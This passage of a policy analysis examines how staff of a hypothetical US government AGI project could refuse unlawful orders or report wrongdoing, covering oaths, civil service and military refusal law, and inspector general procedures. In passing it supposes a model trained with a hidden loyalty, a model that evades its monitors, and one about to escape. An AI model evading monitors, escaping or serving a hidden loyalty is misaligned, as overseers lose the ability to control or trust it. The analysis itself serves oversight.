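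Thibeau (2025), in *Americans Should Not Tolerate an Unruly Military Elite*, accuses senior officers of using the Constitution to get round the civilians who command them. He runs the American Military Project at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, and was defending the defence secretary's refusal to promote Lieutenant General Douglas Sims. Thibeau argues that the Constitution puts the military under elected leaders, so an officer keeps the oath by following the orders of his superiors and, ultimately, of the president, rather than by acting as a constitutional scholar. He also writes that officers invoke a constitutional duty when a president threatens the defence establishment but don't object to orders that make it more powerful.

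His concern about elected control is serious, and it is also why a project should not give every engineer a veto. Critics could easily make his charge of selectivity against researchers too, many of whom have strong political views.

The usual reply is that the oath supports refusal only when an order is unlawful. Thibeau himself writes that officers must obey "lawful orders", so the two sides are closer than they sound. Most defenders of refusal don't claim a right to resist orders that are merely foolish. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn write in a 2021 article that civilians have "a right to be wrong". Elected leaders decide because the Constitution and the voters gave them the authority, even if the generals know better. The National Defense University includes the article in a course reader for senior officers, with discussion questions about whether their oath can ever override an order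 they consider unwise. On Feaver and Kohn's account, it cannot, and officers may argue against such an order but must then carry it out.

Who decides whether an order is lawful remains in dispute. Suppose the director hands the engineer a memo in which government lawyers approve the search of candidates' messages. Thibeau would presumably expect the engineer to accept it, since he objects to officers who act as constitutional interpreters. The Bulwark expects officers to use independent judgement. The oath doesn't settle this, because both sides can say they are defending the Constitution.

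The enlisted oath is a problem for Thibeau's reading. If allegiance to the Constitution already meant obeying the president, Congress had no need to add a separate promise to obey him. Thibeau could reply that the longer text spells out for new recruits what officers already understand, but it would be odd to leave the clause out of the oath sworn by the people with the most power to disobey. The oath to the Constitution is better read as making obedience the normal rule while allowing exceptions, though it gives staff no way to identify them. Staff of an AGI project would often struggle to do so, because courts will have ruled on few of the things such a project could do.

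### A reason to give in public

An engineer who refuses to search the messages will have to explain herself, probably to a manager who thinks she is being political. The manager can answer "I disagree with this" by saying that her opinion does not matter, but has to address the legality of the order if she says "I swore to defend the Constitution, and this breaks it." Her colleagues in the room swore the same oath, and they may be more willing to join her if she appeals to it than if they would have to endorse her politics.

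Rundstedt and Manstein used their oath to Hitler to turn down a plot against him. It gave them a respectable reason to refuse without discussing whether he deserved their obedience. A constitutional oath gives people the same kind of ready-made reason to refuse when they are asked to help a leader break the law.

However, a hostile leader can still attack people who have a good reason for what they do. In November 2025, six members of Congress released a video reminding military and intelligence personnel that they must not obey illegal orders. As The Bulwark recounts, President Trump suggested that this was sedition and that the lawmakers should be imprisoned or executed, and they began to receive death threats. They were elected politicians speaking in public, whereas an engineer in a secret project would be heard only by a few cleared colleagues, and fewer people would learn how her managers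 had treated her.

### What experiments show

Oaths might also work through conscience, by making it harder for people to do wrong and still think well of themselves. *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money online by sorting odd and even numbers against the clock. They reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount as a "tax" that went to the Red Cross. The researchers knew the true figures but did not punish anyone for lying. Average earnings were 49p, so a typical participant could gain about 17p by reporting nothing.

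A control group of 953 people took no oath. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of 21 oaths, from a plain promise to give honest information to appeals to honour, trust or guilt. On average, the control group reported 82.3% of its true income, and the oath groups together reported 86.2%. This is a very small effect, at 0.09 standard deviations. Ten of the oaths did reliably better than no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

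The most successful oath specifically promised honest reporting of income from the sorting task. In the control group, 31.3% of people cheated, compared with 18.5% of those who took this oath. An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden did nearly as well. Oaths that invoked honour, trust, empathy or good character had no reliable effect. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist not involved in the study, told Scientific American (*Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*) that "subtle hints are not sufficient". These differences between oaths are tentative, because no oath reliably beat the plain promise to be honest once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

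Other experiments also found that oaths reduce dishonesty, though not in every case. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a series of studies by some of the same researchers, found an average effect of 0.13, but in one of the studies people who took the oath cheated more. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, people training for management played a game in which they could lie to a partner. Signing an oath cut the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The oath did much more to prevent lies at the partner's expense than lies that benefited both players. That is discouraging for a secret project, where keeping quiet about a colleague's misconduct may benefit both employees.

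All of this is weak evidence about defying a superior. The participants in the tax game were privately tempted to lie, not ordered to, and honesty cost them only pennies. The engineer is under pressure from someone who controls her job and security clearance, and she might lose her career if she refuses. She may also be unsure whether the order is unlawful, and the people around her may be telling her that it is fine, whereas the participants knew that under-reporting was wrong. A closer test would have an authority figure instruct people to do something improper, with a real penalty for refusing, and compare those who had sworn an oath with those who had not.

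Participants also took their oath within minutes of the temptation, whereas a civil servant may swear once and receive her first unlawful order ten years later. Military officers at least repeat the oath each time they are promoted. Even within the experiment, participants who swore just before reporting their income did slightly better than those who swore before the sorting task (87.4% against 85.0%).

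### A draft for AGI project staff

An oath for the project could keep the American promise to the Constitution and add a few specific commitments:

> I swear (or affirm) that I will support and defend the Constitution of the United States. In this work I owe no allegiance to any person, party or company. I will carry out lawful instructions, including those I think unwise. I will not knowingly help anyone use this project's AI systems unlawfully or build a hidden loyalty into them. If I am ordered to do so, I will refuse and report the order to an official who may lawfully hear it.

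The words "no allegiance to any person" do the most to settle a conflict of loyalties. The present American oath only implies them. Stating them outright would also make it clear that anyone who later demanded a personal pledge was asking staff to break their oath.

The phrase "including those I think unwise" is meant to address the fear that engineers would use the oath to overrule elected leaders. It might reduce support for the oath among researchers who want room for ethical objections to lawful work. Without it, though, a president would have good grounds for saying that the staff had used the oath to give themselves a veto.

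The word "knowingly" is there so that an employee does not break her oath by improving a search tool whose use she could not have guessed. But a director can exploit the word by telling staff less, and an employee who suspects something can avoid breaking her oath by not asking questions.

The clause on hidden loyalties names the forbidden act because of experimental evidence that this may work better than appealing to good character. It is also the clause most likely to conflict with the rest of the oath. If no statute forbids engineers to train a model to secretly favour one person, an order to do so might be lawful, and staff would have sworn both to obey it and to refuse it. To avoid this, Congress would have to outlaw hidden loyalties in the same act that created the oath. That act should also fix the oath's wording so that no director could change it, and could require staff to repeat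 the oath whenever they gain access to a new model.

The draft leaves out "solemnly" and any mention of honour because an oath sworn "upon my honor" did no better in the tax game than a plain declaration. It also leaves out "so help me God", which staff could add if they wished.

The last sentence places the heaviest duty on staff and depends most on other laws. "Refuse" means little unless the law forbids managers to punish a refusal, and "an official who may lawfully hear it" must be a real person who has the right clearance and does not answer to the director. Until both exist, an engineer could lose her clearance and her career for keeping a promise the government required her to make.

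## When may government staff refuse an order?

Most American civil servants may refuse an order that would make them break a law, rule or regulation, and their managers may not punish them for it. Staff of intelligence agencies have no such right, and since March 2026 the government has been able to take it away from career staff in policy jobs. Soldiers must disobey orders that are obviously criminal, but a soldier who refuses an order that a judge later finds lawful can go to prison. All these rules concern unlawful orders, so they do little for an engineer whose orders are legal but dangerous. She may get many such orders, because few laws yet cover what a powerful new AI could do.

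### Civil servants

Under section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5 of the US Code, a federal manager may not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise an employee for refusing an order that "would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". Such a penalty is one of the "prohibited personnel practices" listed in that section.

Until 2017 the paragraph protected only staff who refused an order to break "a law". Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who oversaw a contract, said his supervisor had ordered him to make the contractor rehire a dismissed subcontractor. Rainey refused because he thought this would breach the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, and his supervisor took away his contract duties. In *Rainey v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2016), a federal appeals court held that "a law" meant a statute, so the paragraph did not protect someone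 who refused to break a regulation. Congress responded with the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, which added "rule, or regulation" to the paragraph.

Those three words would matter a good deal in an AGI project. Congress has passed few statutes on how to run advanced AI, so most of the limits an engineer could cite would be in regulations and security standards.

An employee punished for refusing an order can complain to the Office of Special Counsel. If the office has not resolved her case within 120 days, she can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal staff. She has to show that her refusal contributed to the punishment. The agency then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even if she had not refused. The board can order the agency to reinstate her with back pay.

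This standard favours employees, but the paragraph on refusal lacks wording found in the neighbouring provision on whistleblowing, which protects anyone who "reasonably believes" she is reporting illegality. Read literally, the paragraph on refusal protects an engineer only if the order really would have broken a rule. If she has misread a complicated regulation, she may lose even though her mistake was reasonable.

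Section 2302 also leaves out the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies. The president can exclude any other unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, if he does so before the agency punishes the employee. Separate laws protect some disclosures by intelligence staff but give them no matching right to refuse.

An engineer at the Energy Department would therefore have a right that an engineer doing the same work at the NSA would lack. A president who wanted compliant staff could put the project inside an intelligence agency and truthfully say that this would help protect the models from foreign spies.

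### The 2026 change to civil service status

On 5 February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment rules, published a regulation creating a job category called Schedule Policy/Career. It took effect on 9 March. Agencies can move career posts that influence policy into this category and then dismiss the staff who hold them without the usual procedures or appeals. The rule mentions poor performance and misconduct, but also employees who obstruct democracy by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives".

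Staff whom the government moves into the new category lose the statutory right to refuse because their posts fall under an old exception to Section 2302. The section does not cover posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* explains.

Schedule Policy/Career employees instead get a policy written by their own agency. OPM's *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026) is a template for agencies to adapt. It covers the practices listed in section 2302, so on paper staff may still refuse unlawful orders. But they cannot ask the Office of Special Counsel for a remedy. OPM (2026) confirms that the employing agencies will enforce the protections.

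Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, objects to staff who refuse the administration's "lawful objectives and orders", as quoted in Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). In principle, that wording leaves room to refuse unlawful orders. Kupor says "the whistleblower protections are there", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*, but the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) argues in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that they will be "merely symbolic" without independent enforcement. POGO's argument is stronger when an order comes from the top of an agency, because the people who gave it would also control the process for deciding whether it was lawful.

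An engineer who maintains servers would probably stay outside the new category. Staff who write the rules on access to models, or advise the director on which safety tests a model must pass, could well fall inside it, and their refusals would be among the most useful. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some career staff can regain their protections by transferring to a post outside the category. But they would have to leave the job in which their refusal mattered.

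### Soldiers

The armed forces might run an AGI project, as the Army ran the Manhattan Project, or lend officers to one. Those officers would face much harsher rules on refusal than civilian staff. In *(Un)lawful Orders*, Ghiotto explains that military courts presume an order is lawful and that a soldier disobeys "at his own peril". A serviceman named Kisala refused an anthrax vaccination because he believed the order to take it was unlawful. A court-martial sentenced him to thirty days' confinement, reduction to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge, and he lost his appeal.

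The presumption does not cover a plainly illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. In the leading case, Lieutenant William Calley's platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, though at least one of his men refused to join in the shooting. Calley said he was following orders. The military judge told the jury that an unlawful order excuses the person who follows it, unless he knows it is unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would know. The jury convicted Calley of murdering 22 people.

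The combined effect of these rules depends on what a judge later decides about the order.

| The judge finds the order | If the soldier obeyed | If the soldier refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Guilty of disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Excused, unless the soldier knew | Not guilty |
| Obviously unlawful | Guilty of any crime committed | Not guilty |

A soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful takes less legal risk by obeying, because he can be punished for obeying only if the order was obviously unlawful, but can be punished for refusing if a judge later finds that it was lawful. The legal scholar Mark Osiel, whom Ghiotto quotes, writes that an act is not manifestly illegal if its wrongfulness emerges "only by a trip to the library". Past cases also give the soldier little help in predicting how a judge will rule. Ghiotto found that other cases had cited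 the Calley appeal only 42 times since 1973, and never to decide whether an order was obviously unlawful.

This standard is easier to apply to atrocities than to orders about computer systems. Anyone can see that shooting children is a crime, but an order to change a model's access settings looks like routine administration, and an officer might need to do a lot of legal research to find out whether it was legal.

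A president also runs less risk of prosecution for giving an order than subordinates do for obeying it. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Subordinates don't have this immunity. A president's order can still be unlawful even if nobody can prosecute the president for giving it.

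### The "illegal orders" video

The government's reaction to a video that six Democratic lawmakers released on 18 November 2025 shows how contentious even a general statement of these rules can be. All six were veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services. In the video, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." The lawmakers did not say which orders they had in mind. At the time, the administration was sending National Guard troops into American cities and attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs.

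The Bulwark, although sympathetic, suggested that the video blurred the difference between officers' and enlisted soldiers' duties by appearing to address everyone in uniform.

Within a week of the video, the Defense Department opened a review of Kelly and said it might recall him to active duty for a court-martial. On 5 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him, began proceedings that could cut his retirement rank and pay, and warned that further statements might lead to prosecution. Hegseth's censure letter also punished Kelly for other criticism. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists Kelly's complaints that military leaders were firing admirals and generals and surrounding themselves with "yes men".

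Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). Leon found that Kelly would probably win his free speech claim. Courts allow the military to restrict what serving personnel say, but Leon noted that no court had extended those limits to retired personnel. By then, a grand jury had refused to charge the lawmakers, according to PBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Kelly* (2026).

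The government appealed later that month. At the hearing on 7 May, two of the three appeals judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). Reason (2026) reports that Judge Nina Pillard pointed out that Kelly had never urged anyone to disobey lawful orders. A search found no ruling later than the February injunction, and Law360's case listing, *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026), showed no appeals decision as of June.

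Hegseth's letter accused Kelly of describing "lawful military operations as illegal" and advising troops to refuse orders connected with them. Kelly had told CNN that he would have refused to carry out a second strike to kill survivors of an attack on a boat. A leader who is sure that all his orders are lawful will hear any reminder about illegal orders as a call to disobey lawful ones. The director of an AGI project could treat an engineer's question about legality the same way.

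Leon's decision would not help her much. It protects a retired officer's speech, but does not settle whether any order was unlawful or whether anyone in service may refuse one. Serving personnel are still subject to the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Parker v. Levy*, which upheld the punishment of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers not to go to Vietnam. An officer on an AGI project who circulated Kelly's exact words among colleagues could not rely on Leon's decision.

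### An engineer who declines

Suppose the director of a federal AGI project tells an engineer to give a senior official an account on the most capable model and to switch off the logs for that account. The director mentions sensitive national security work but gives no details.

She first has to find a law that the order would break. No general federal statute requires agencies to log every use of an AI model. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their important decisions and activities, but it may not cover everything the official types into the model. Her best ground is probably information security law, which requires agencies to protect their computer systems under binding standards that call for records of who did what. Under the 2016 *Rainey* decision this might not have been enough, because the detailed duty to keep logs is in the standards and not in the statute,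 but her case has been much stronger since 2017.

She could also cite the project's own access policy. But if the director wrote the policy, he may be able to change it or grant an exception, and the security standards also allow senior officials some exceptions. A valid exception would make the order lawful. She should therefore ask for the instruction in writing and for the name of whoever approved the exception. This is much less risky than refusing. An honest director can easily comply, but one who wants no trace of the official's activity will be reluctant to write a memo about it.

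The official's use of the system may be the more serious crime. If he plans to search opponents' messages, the engineer would be helping him break the law. But she does not know his plans, and without logs the search may never be discovered.

#### A secret legal opinion

Suppose the director says that government lawyers have approved the arrangement in a classified opinion that she is not allowed to read. The opinion probably comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The office's opinions work much like binding precedent within that branch unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Ghiotto argues that the office tends to find justifications for what presidents want to do, and that its approval gives an order a "gloss" of legality that subordinates find hard to question. One opinion he cites, from October 2001, covers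 the use of military force against terrorists inside the United States. The public did not see it until 2009.

A legal opinion cannot repeal a statute, and a court can reject it. But it may be right that the president can waive a rule the executive branch made for itself. If so, the engineer has no unlawful order to refuse. She can't tell whether the opinion is sound without reading it, and she can't show it to her own lawyer.

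The opinion also makes it safer for her to obey, because a person of ordinary sense could reasonably assume that the Justice Department knows the law. After the dispute over harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects, Congress provided in 2005 that courts should treat good-faith reliance on legal advice as an important factor when the people involved claim they did not know the practices were unlawful. The opinion makes refusal riskier, since she would be setting her reading of the law against that of the government's senior lawyers.

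Ghiotto wants military lawyers to be more independent so that officers can get better legal advice. An AGI project could similarly give staff access to a lawyer who has the right clearances, does not report to the director, and may read any legal opinion the director relies on.

#### What happens to her

The consequences of declining depend on her employment status.

| Status | Protection if she declines | Who decides whether she was right |
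|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil servant | Statutory right to refuse | Merit Systems Protection Board, then the courts |
| Schedule Policy/Career | Her agency's internal policy | Her agency |
| Civilian at an intelligence agency | No statutory right to refuse | Her agency |
| Military officer | A defence if the order was unlawful | A military judge |

As an ordinary civil servant, she has a reasonable chance if the logging standard was binding and nobody had validly waived it. A secret opinion would weaken her case but might not defeat it, because the board and the courts can interpret the standard for themselves. She might still be out of work for many months while they decided.

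If the employee is in the Schedule Policy/Career category, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion that the order is lawful could decide her case. The officials hearing her complaint work in the executive branch, where that office's view normally prevails, so they would have to find that she had refused a lawful order. At an intelligence agency, she could still raise her concern through a reporting channel, but she would have no legal right to refuse the work in the meantime.

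A military officer would be in the most danger. Switching off a log does not look like an atrocity, so she probably has no duty to disobey, and the presumption that orders are lawful would weaken her case for refusing. If a legal opinion supported the order, she could expect a court-martial for refusing and no punishment for obeying. Her position would change if the director admitted that the official wanted the account to spy on opponents.

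A director could avoid a dispute over the order by having the employee's clearance revoked on some other pretext. She would then lose her job because she could not do it without a clearance. Leon notes in the opinion that courts generally may not review the merits of a clearance decision, although judges in Washington have heard constitutional claims about how officials reached one.

### Lawful but dangerous orders

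The engineer in this example can at least point to a rule. She might have none if the director told her to release a model before safety tests had finished, reserve the best version for one official, or train a model to follow the president's lawful instructions without raising ethical objections. Agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers. A model could use such data to reconstruct the daily movements of everyone who donates to the opposition, and it is unsettled how far current law forbids this. Legislators usually ban harms after seeing them, and nobody has yet seen what a government could do with AGI.

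In *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, examines a similar problem in the armed forces. He considers a president who orders troops to use force at home in a way that looks lawful but threatens civil liberties. The senior general has sworn to defend a constitution that protects those liberties and also puts elected civilians in charge of the military, so he risks betraying part of it whether he obeys or refuses. Maurer concludes that professional norms and military criminal law don't resolve the conflict. He wants Congress to pass a limited safe-harbour statute to protect senior commanders who defy such orders in extreme cases.

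A version for an AGI project might cover only a few named posts, such as the heads of model security and safety testing. That would limit the risk of unelected engineers overruling a president on policy. But a president could fill those posts with loyalists far more easily than replace a whole staff, and the engineers who receive the instructions would still have no protection.

Congress could instead make more of the dangerous orders unlawful. The civil service right to refuse now covers orders that would violate regulations as well as statutes, so a rule requiring all use of the project's models to be logged would entitle most civilian staff to refuse the director's request. The rule would have to come from Congress or from a body the director doesn't control, so that he couldn't waive it. This approach lets elected legislators, or people they appoint, set the limits, and it spares the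 engineer from having to defend her personal ethics. However, it works only for dangers that somebody foresaw, and in AI a list of those may go out of date quickly.

### A right based on danger

Workplace safety law allows some refusals even when the employer's order breaks no specific rule. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers at an appliance factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen about twenty feet above the floor. Another worker had died falling through it less than two weeks earlier. The foreman sent the two workers home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files.

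The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that protected workers who refuse dangerous tasks. A worker may refuse a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to get help through the usual channels. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to fix the problem. A similar rule covers federal employees.

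This right covers reasonable mistakes. If the screen had been sound, the workers could still have won by showing that their fear was reasonable. The civil service paragraph, read literally, has no such allowance for an engineer who misreads a regulation, and Kisala's belief that his order was unlawful did not protect him. A rule for AGI staff could use the same test as the workers' right, protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a task would cause a catastrophe or help somebody seize power unlawfully.

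Much of the rest of the rule would need rewriting. The factory workers feared for their own lives, while an engineer who trains a dangerous model is usually in no more danger than anyone else. Judges are familiar with falls from a height, so they can tell a reasonable fear of one from an unreasonable one. AI experts disagree widely about which models are dangerous, so a court might find almost any fear reasonable, or none. The requirement that there be no time for other channels would work if a model were about to escape, but it would probably rule out refusal in a slow abuse of power, where staff have weeks to report what they know.

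The court also stressed that the workers could only avoid the danger themselves; they had no power to make Whirlpool repair the screen or to keep other workers off it. A refusal that protects one worker's life has achieved its purpose even if a colleague takes the job. But an engineer who refuses to create an unlogged account has achieved almost nothing if the director gets a colleague to create it.

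Suppose ten engineers can each create the account, and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so the director will almost certainly find someone willing. If the system instead requires approval from two particular people, each with the same 70% chance of refusing, he has only a 9% chance of getting the account. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters who can do a task as well as who may refuse it.

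Some refusals stop the work. A commander can hold back a whole unit, as some South Korean commanders did in December 2024, and the pause Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would let one employee halt a training run for everyone. Most engineers don't have that power, but a project could give it to some of them by requiring two named people to approve any change to the logs or to a model's training goals, so that either could block a change by refusing. The director could respond by replacing them with more compliant people, so someone other than the director would have to control the appointments.

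## How can government staff report wrongdoing inside a classified project?

Staff of a classified project may report wrongdoing to an inspector general and, through that office, to Congress. A complaint from intelligence staff takes about three weeks to reach Congress if everyone meets the deadlines, and the head of their agency or the director of national intelligence normally sees it first. If managers punish an employee for complaining, she can appeal inside the executive branch but usually cannot sue. Civil servants at the Energy Department have better options. But if the government ran the project as a special access programme, only a few legislators might know enough about it to understand a complaint.

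### The urgent concern procedure

Congress created the main reporting route for intelligence staff in 1998 with the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act. The Act set out how staff could complain but did not protect them from reprisal, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a Congressional Research Service history (DeVine, 2024). Three statutes now contain versions of the route. The broadest, section 3033 of title 50, applies to complaints to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, whose remit covers all eighteen US intelligence organisations.

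Suppose an intelligence agency runs the AGI project, and its director tells an engineer to connect a model to the private messages of opposition candidates. Under the current text, in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, her complaint would go through three steps:

1. She gives the inspector general a written complaint and confirms that she intends to report it to Congress.
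2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the director of national intelligence.
3. The director of national intelligence has 7 calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.

The 14-day period now starts when she gives her confirmation. Until December 2024 it started when the office received the complaint, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. If she now writes only that she thinks the order is illegal, her complaint is an ordinary one with no deadline.

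The same 2024 law lets the engineer tell the inspector general about something she had no clearance to see, provided she follows the security procedures. It also requires the office to write down her complaint if she cannot do so herself.

She may go to the committees directly if the inspector general does not find her complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately. But she must first send the director of national intelligence, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she plans to contact the committees. She must then get and follow the director's instructions on how to contact them securely. The statute sets no deadline for those instructions, so the director can delay her by not replying.

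The procedure works badly if the complaint is about the official who has to forward it. The other two statutes let an agency head with a conflict of interest hand back a complaint, which then goes through the director of national intelligence or the defence secretary. But the agency head decides whether there is a conflict, and section 3033 has no such clause. If the president put the project under the director of national intelligence, as he did with the Super Intelligence Force, that director would receive complaints about his own orders.

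The law offers two ways around him. When an investigation focuses on a senior intelligence official, the inspector general must report directly to the committees. The engineer may also tell any member of either committee that she has filed a complaint, and when, as long as she does not describe it. If the complaint has not arrived 21 days after that date, the member can ask where it is.

### What counts as an urgent concern

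Within the executive branch, the inspector general alone decides whether a complaint is an urgent concern, and no court may review the decision. Congress made this rule in 2022 after a dispute over a complaint about a president's telephone call with a foreign leader. The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) had concluded that the director of national intelligence did not have to send the complaint to Congress because the call was not an "intelligence activity" under his authority. Later in 2022, Congress dropped the requirement that the activity fall under the director's authority.

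An "urgent concern" can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. Such a problem must be a matter of national security and not "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity or deliberately withholding important facts about one also counts, as does reprisal for reporting an urgent concern.

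A grave danger can qualify even if nobody has broken the law, because a "problem" or a "deficiency" need not be illegal. In this respect, the route is wider than the civil service right to refuse orders. But the danger must come from an intelligence activity. Searching intercepted messages would probably count, but training a general-purpose model for scientists and soldiers might not.

The exclusion of policy disputes is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the engineer reports that a new model has learned to evade its monitors, and the director replies that he knew and accepted the risk to stay ahead of China. He can call that a policy judgement. Her complaint would be much stronger if he had also hidden the test results from the committees, since she could then report the concealment without proving that the risk was unacceptable.

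The inspector general also accepts ordinary complaints about "a substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety", a standard that Hastings-Woodhouse thinks AI staff may struggle to meet. Making one of these complaints does not give staff a right to take it to Congress. A flow chart in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows the urgent concern process ending once the office decides that a complaint does not meet the definition. The statute lets staff approach the committees if the inspector general fails to transmit a complaint, which arguably covers complaints rejected in this way, but an engineer who relied on that reading would be risking her career.

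The office received seven urgent concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none of them to Congress. It decided that three were not urgent concerns and that two came from people who were not entitled to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew and one case was still open. This is a small sample, and other inspectors general handle complaints too.

One complaint alleged that an intelligence employee had told a subordinate to collect information on Americans in breach of the rules. The inspector general rejected it partly because no collection took place and the instruction might have been "deliberative discussion rather than operational tasking". Witnesses also contradicted the complainant, and no records supported the claim. An engineer who refuses an order to search candidates' messages could face the same objection if nobody else carries it out, so having the order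 in writing would help her a great deal.

In another case, the inspector general found that the complainant had no first-hand knowledge of the officials' intentions and was mostly speculating about them. More evidence arrived after the 14 days had passed. Staff of an AGI project would often lack first-hand knowledge too, especially if the director had divided up the work so that few of them knew its purpose.

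The inspector general may not be able to fill those gaps quickly. The law gives the office direct access to records regardless of their classification, but the office has reported that it often has to get them through units "closely associated with or even led by" the people under investigation. The access logs that could prove the engineer's story would probably be on the project's own computers. The director of national intelligence can also stop an investigation to protect "vital national security interests", but must give the committees the reasons within seven days.

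### If her managers punish her

The ordinary whistleblower law does not cover intelligence staff. President Barack Obama gave them their first specific protection from reprisal in 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 19, and Congress put its provisions into law in 2014. Section 3234 of title 50 forbids intelligence agencies to dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise staff for a protected disclosure. Section 3341(j) forbids agencies across the government to take away a security clearance for the same reason.

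Both sections protect staff who report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The report must go to someone the law approves, such as a supervisor or an inspector general. Neither section protects a person who gives classified information to a newspaper.

If the agency suspends the engineer's clearance a month after her complaint, its own inspector general reviews her claim of reprisal first, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). If she loses, she can ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to convene a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency restore her clearance, but the agency's head makes the final decision.

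The rules of evidence also favour the agency. It wins if it shows that it would more likely than not have suspended her anyway, whereas against an ordinary civil servant it would need clear and convincing evidence. The statute requires reviewers to give "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat.

She has no ordinary way to take her case to court, because section 3341(j) gives her no right to sue over the loss of her clearance and section 3234 leaves enforcement to the president. This arrangement may protect her when a middle manager has retaliated to cover up a mistake and the agency's leaders are embarrassed by it, but it offers very little protection if the president wanted the messages searched.

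Appeals can also take years. In the six months to March 2026, the office closed three requests for an external panel and had 28 under evaluation. At that rate it would need more than four years to clear them, even if nobody else applied. In February it moved this work to its legal staff to speed it up. In the same six months it finished six investigations of alleged reprisal and found one claim partly justified and five unsubstantiated. Those five claims may have been weak, but the investigations were slow. Four of the six cases had 2023 file numbers, and an engineer who spends over two years away from frontier AI will find much of her knowledge out of date.

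Anonymity would spare her some of this. The inspector general must not reveal her name without her consent, except to prosecutors or when an investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. But DeVine points out that this duty does not apply to anyone else who learns her identity.

### How the project's home changes the route

According to Congress.wiki, staff of the National Security Agency and three other Defense Department intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to the department's inspector general or to their own agency's inspector general, who acts as a designee. The designee has up to seven days to pass the complaint on.

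Most other civilians in the Defense Department can use the ordinary whistleblower law. Soldiers have their own law, section 1034 of title 10, which forbids anyone to stop them from communicating lawfully with a member of Congress or an inspector general.

Ordinary whistleblower law also covers most civil servants at the Energy Department. It lets them take some classified information straight to Congress without asking the energy secretary, provided that an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and that it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. This could cover information about a dangerous training run or a falsified safety test, but probably not about a model that searches intercepted messages. Staff in the department's intelligence office have to use the urgent concern procedure instead.

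| Where she works | Route to Congress for classified information | Who decides a reprisal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency outside the Defense Department | Urgent concern procedure | Agency head, after reviews by inspectors general |
| NSA or another defence intelligence agency | Urgent concern procedure, starting with the Defense Department's inspector general or a designee | Agency head, after reviews by inspectors general |
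| Elsewhere in the Defense Department, as a civilian | Direct for some information | Merit Systems Protection Board |
| Armed forces | Lawful communication with members of Congress | Military department, after an inspector general's investigation |
| Energy Department, outside its intelligence office | Direct for some information | Merit Systems Protection Board |

The board has no authority over clearances, so an Energy Department engineer who lost hers would have to rely on section 3341(j), like everyone else. If her post were in Schedule Policy/Career, she would lose access to the board as well.

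If the president excludes a foreign intelligence unit from the ordinary whistleblower law, its staff can use the urgent concern procedure instead (GovInfo). Engineers who could have gone directly to Congress would then have to go through an inspector general and an agency head.

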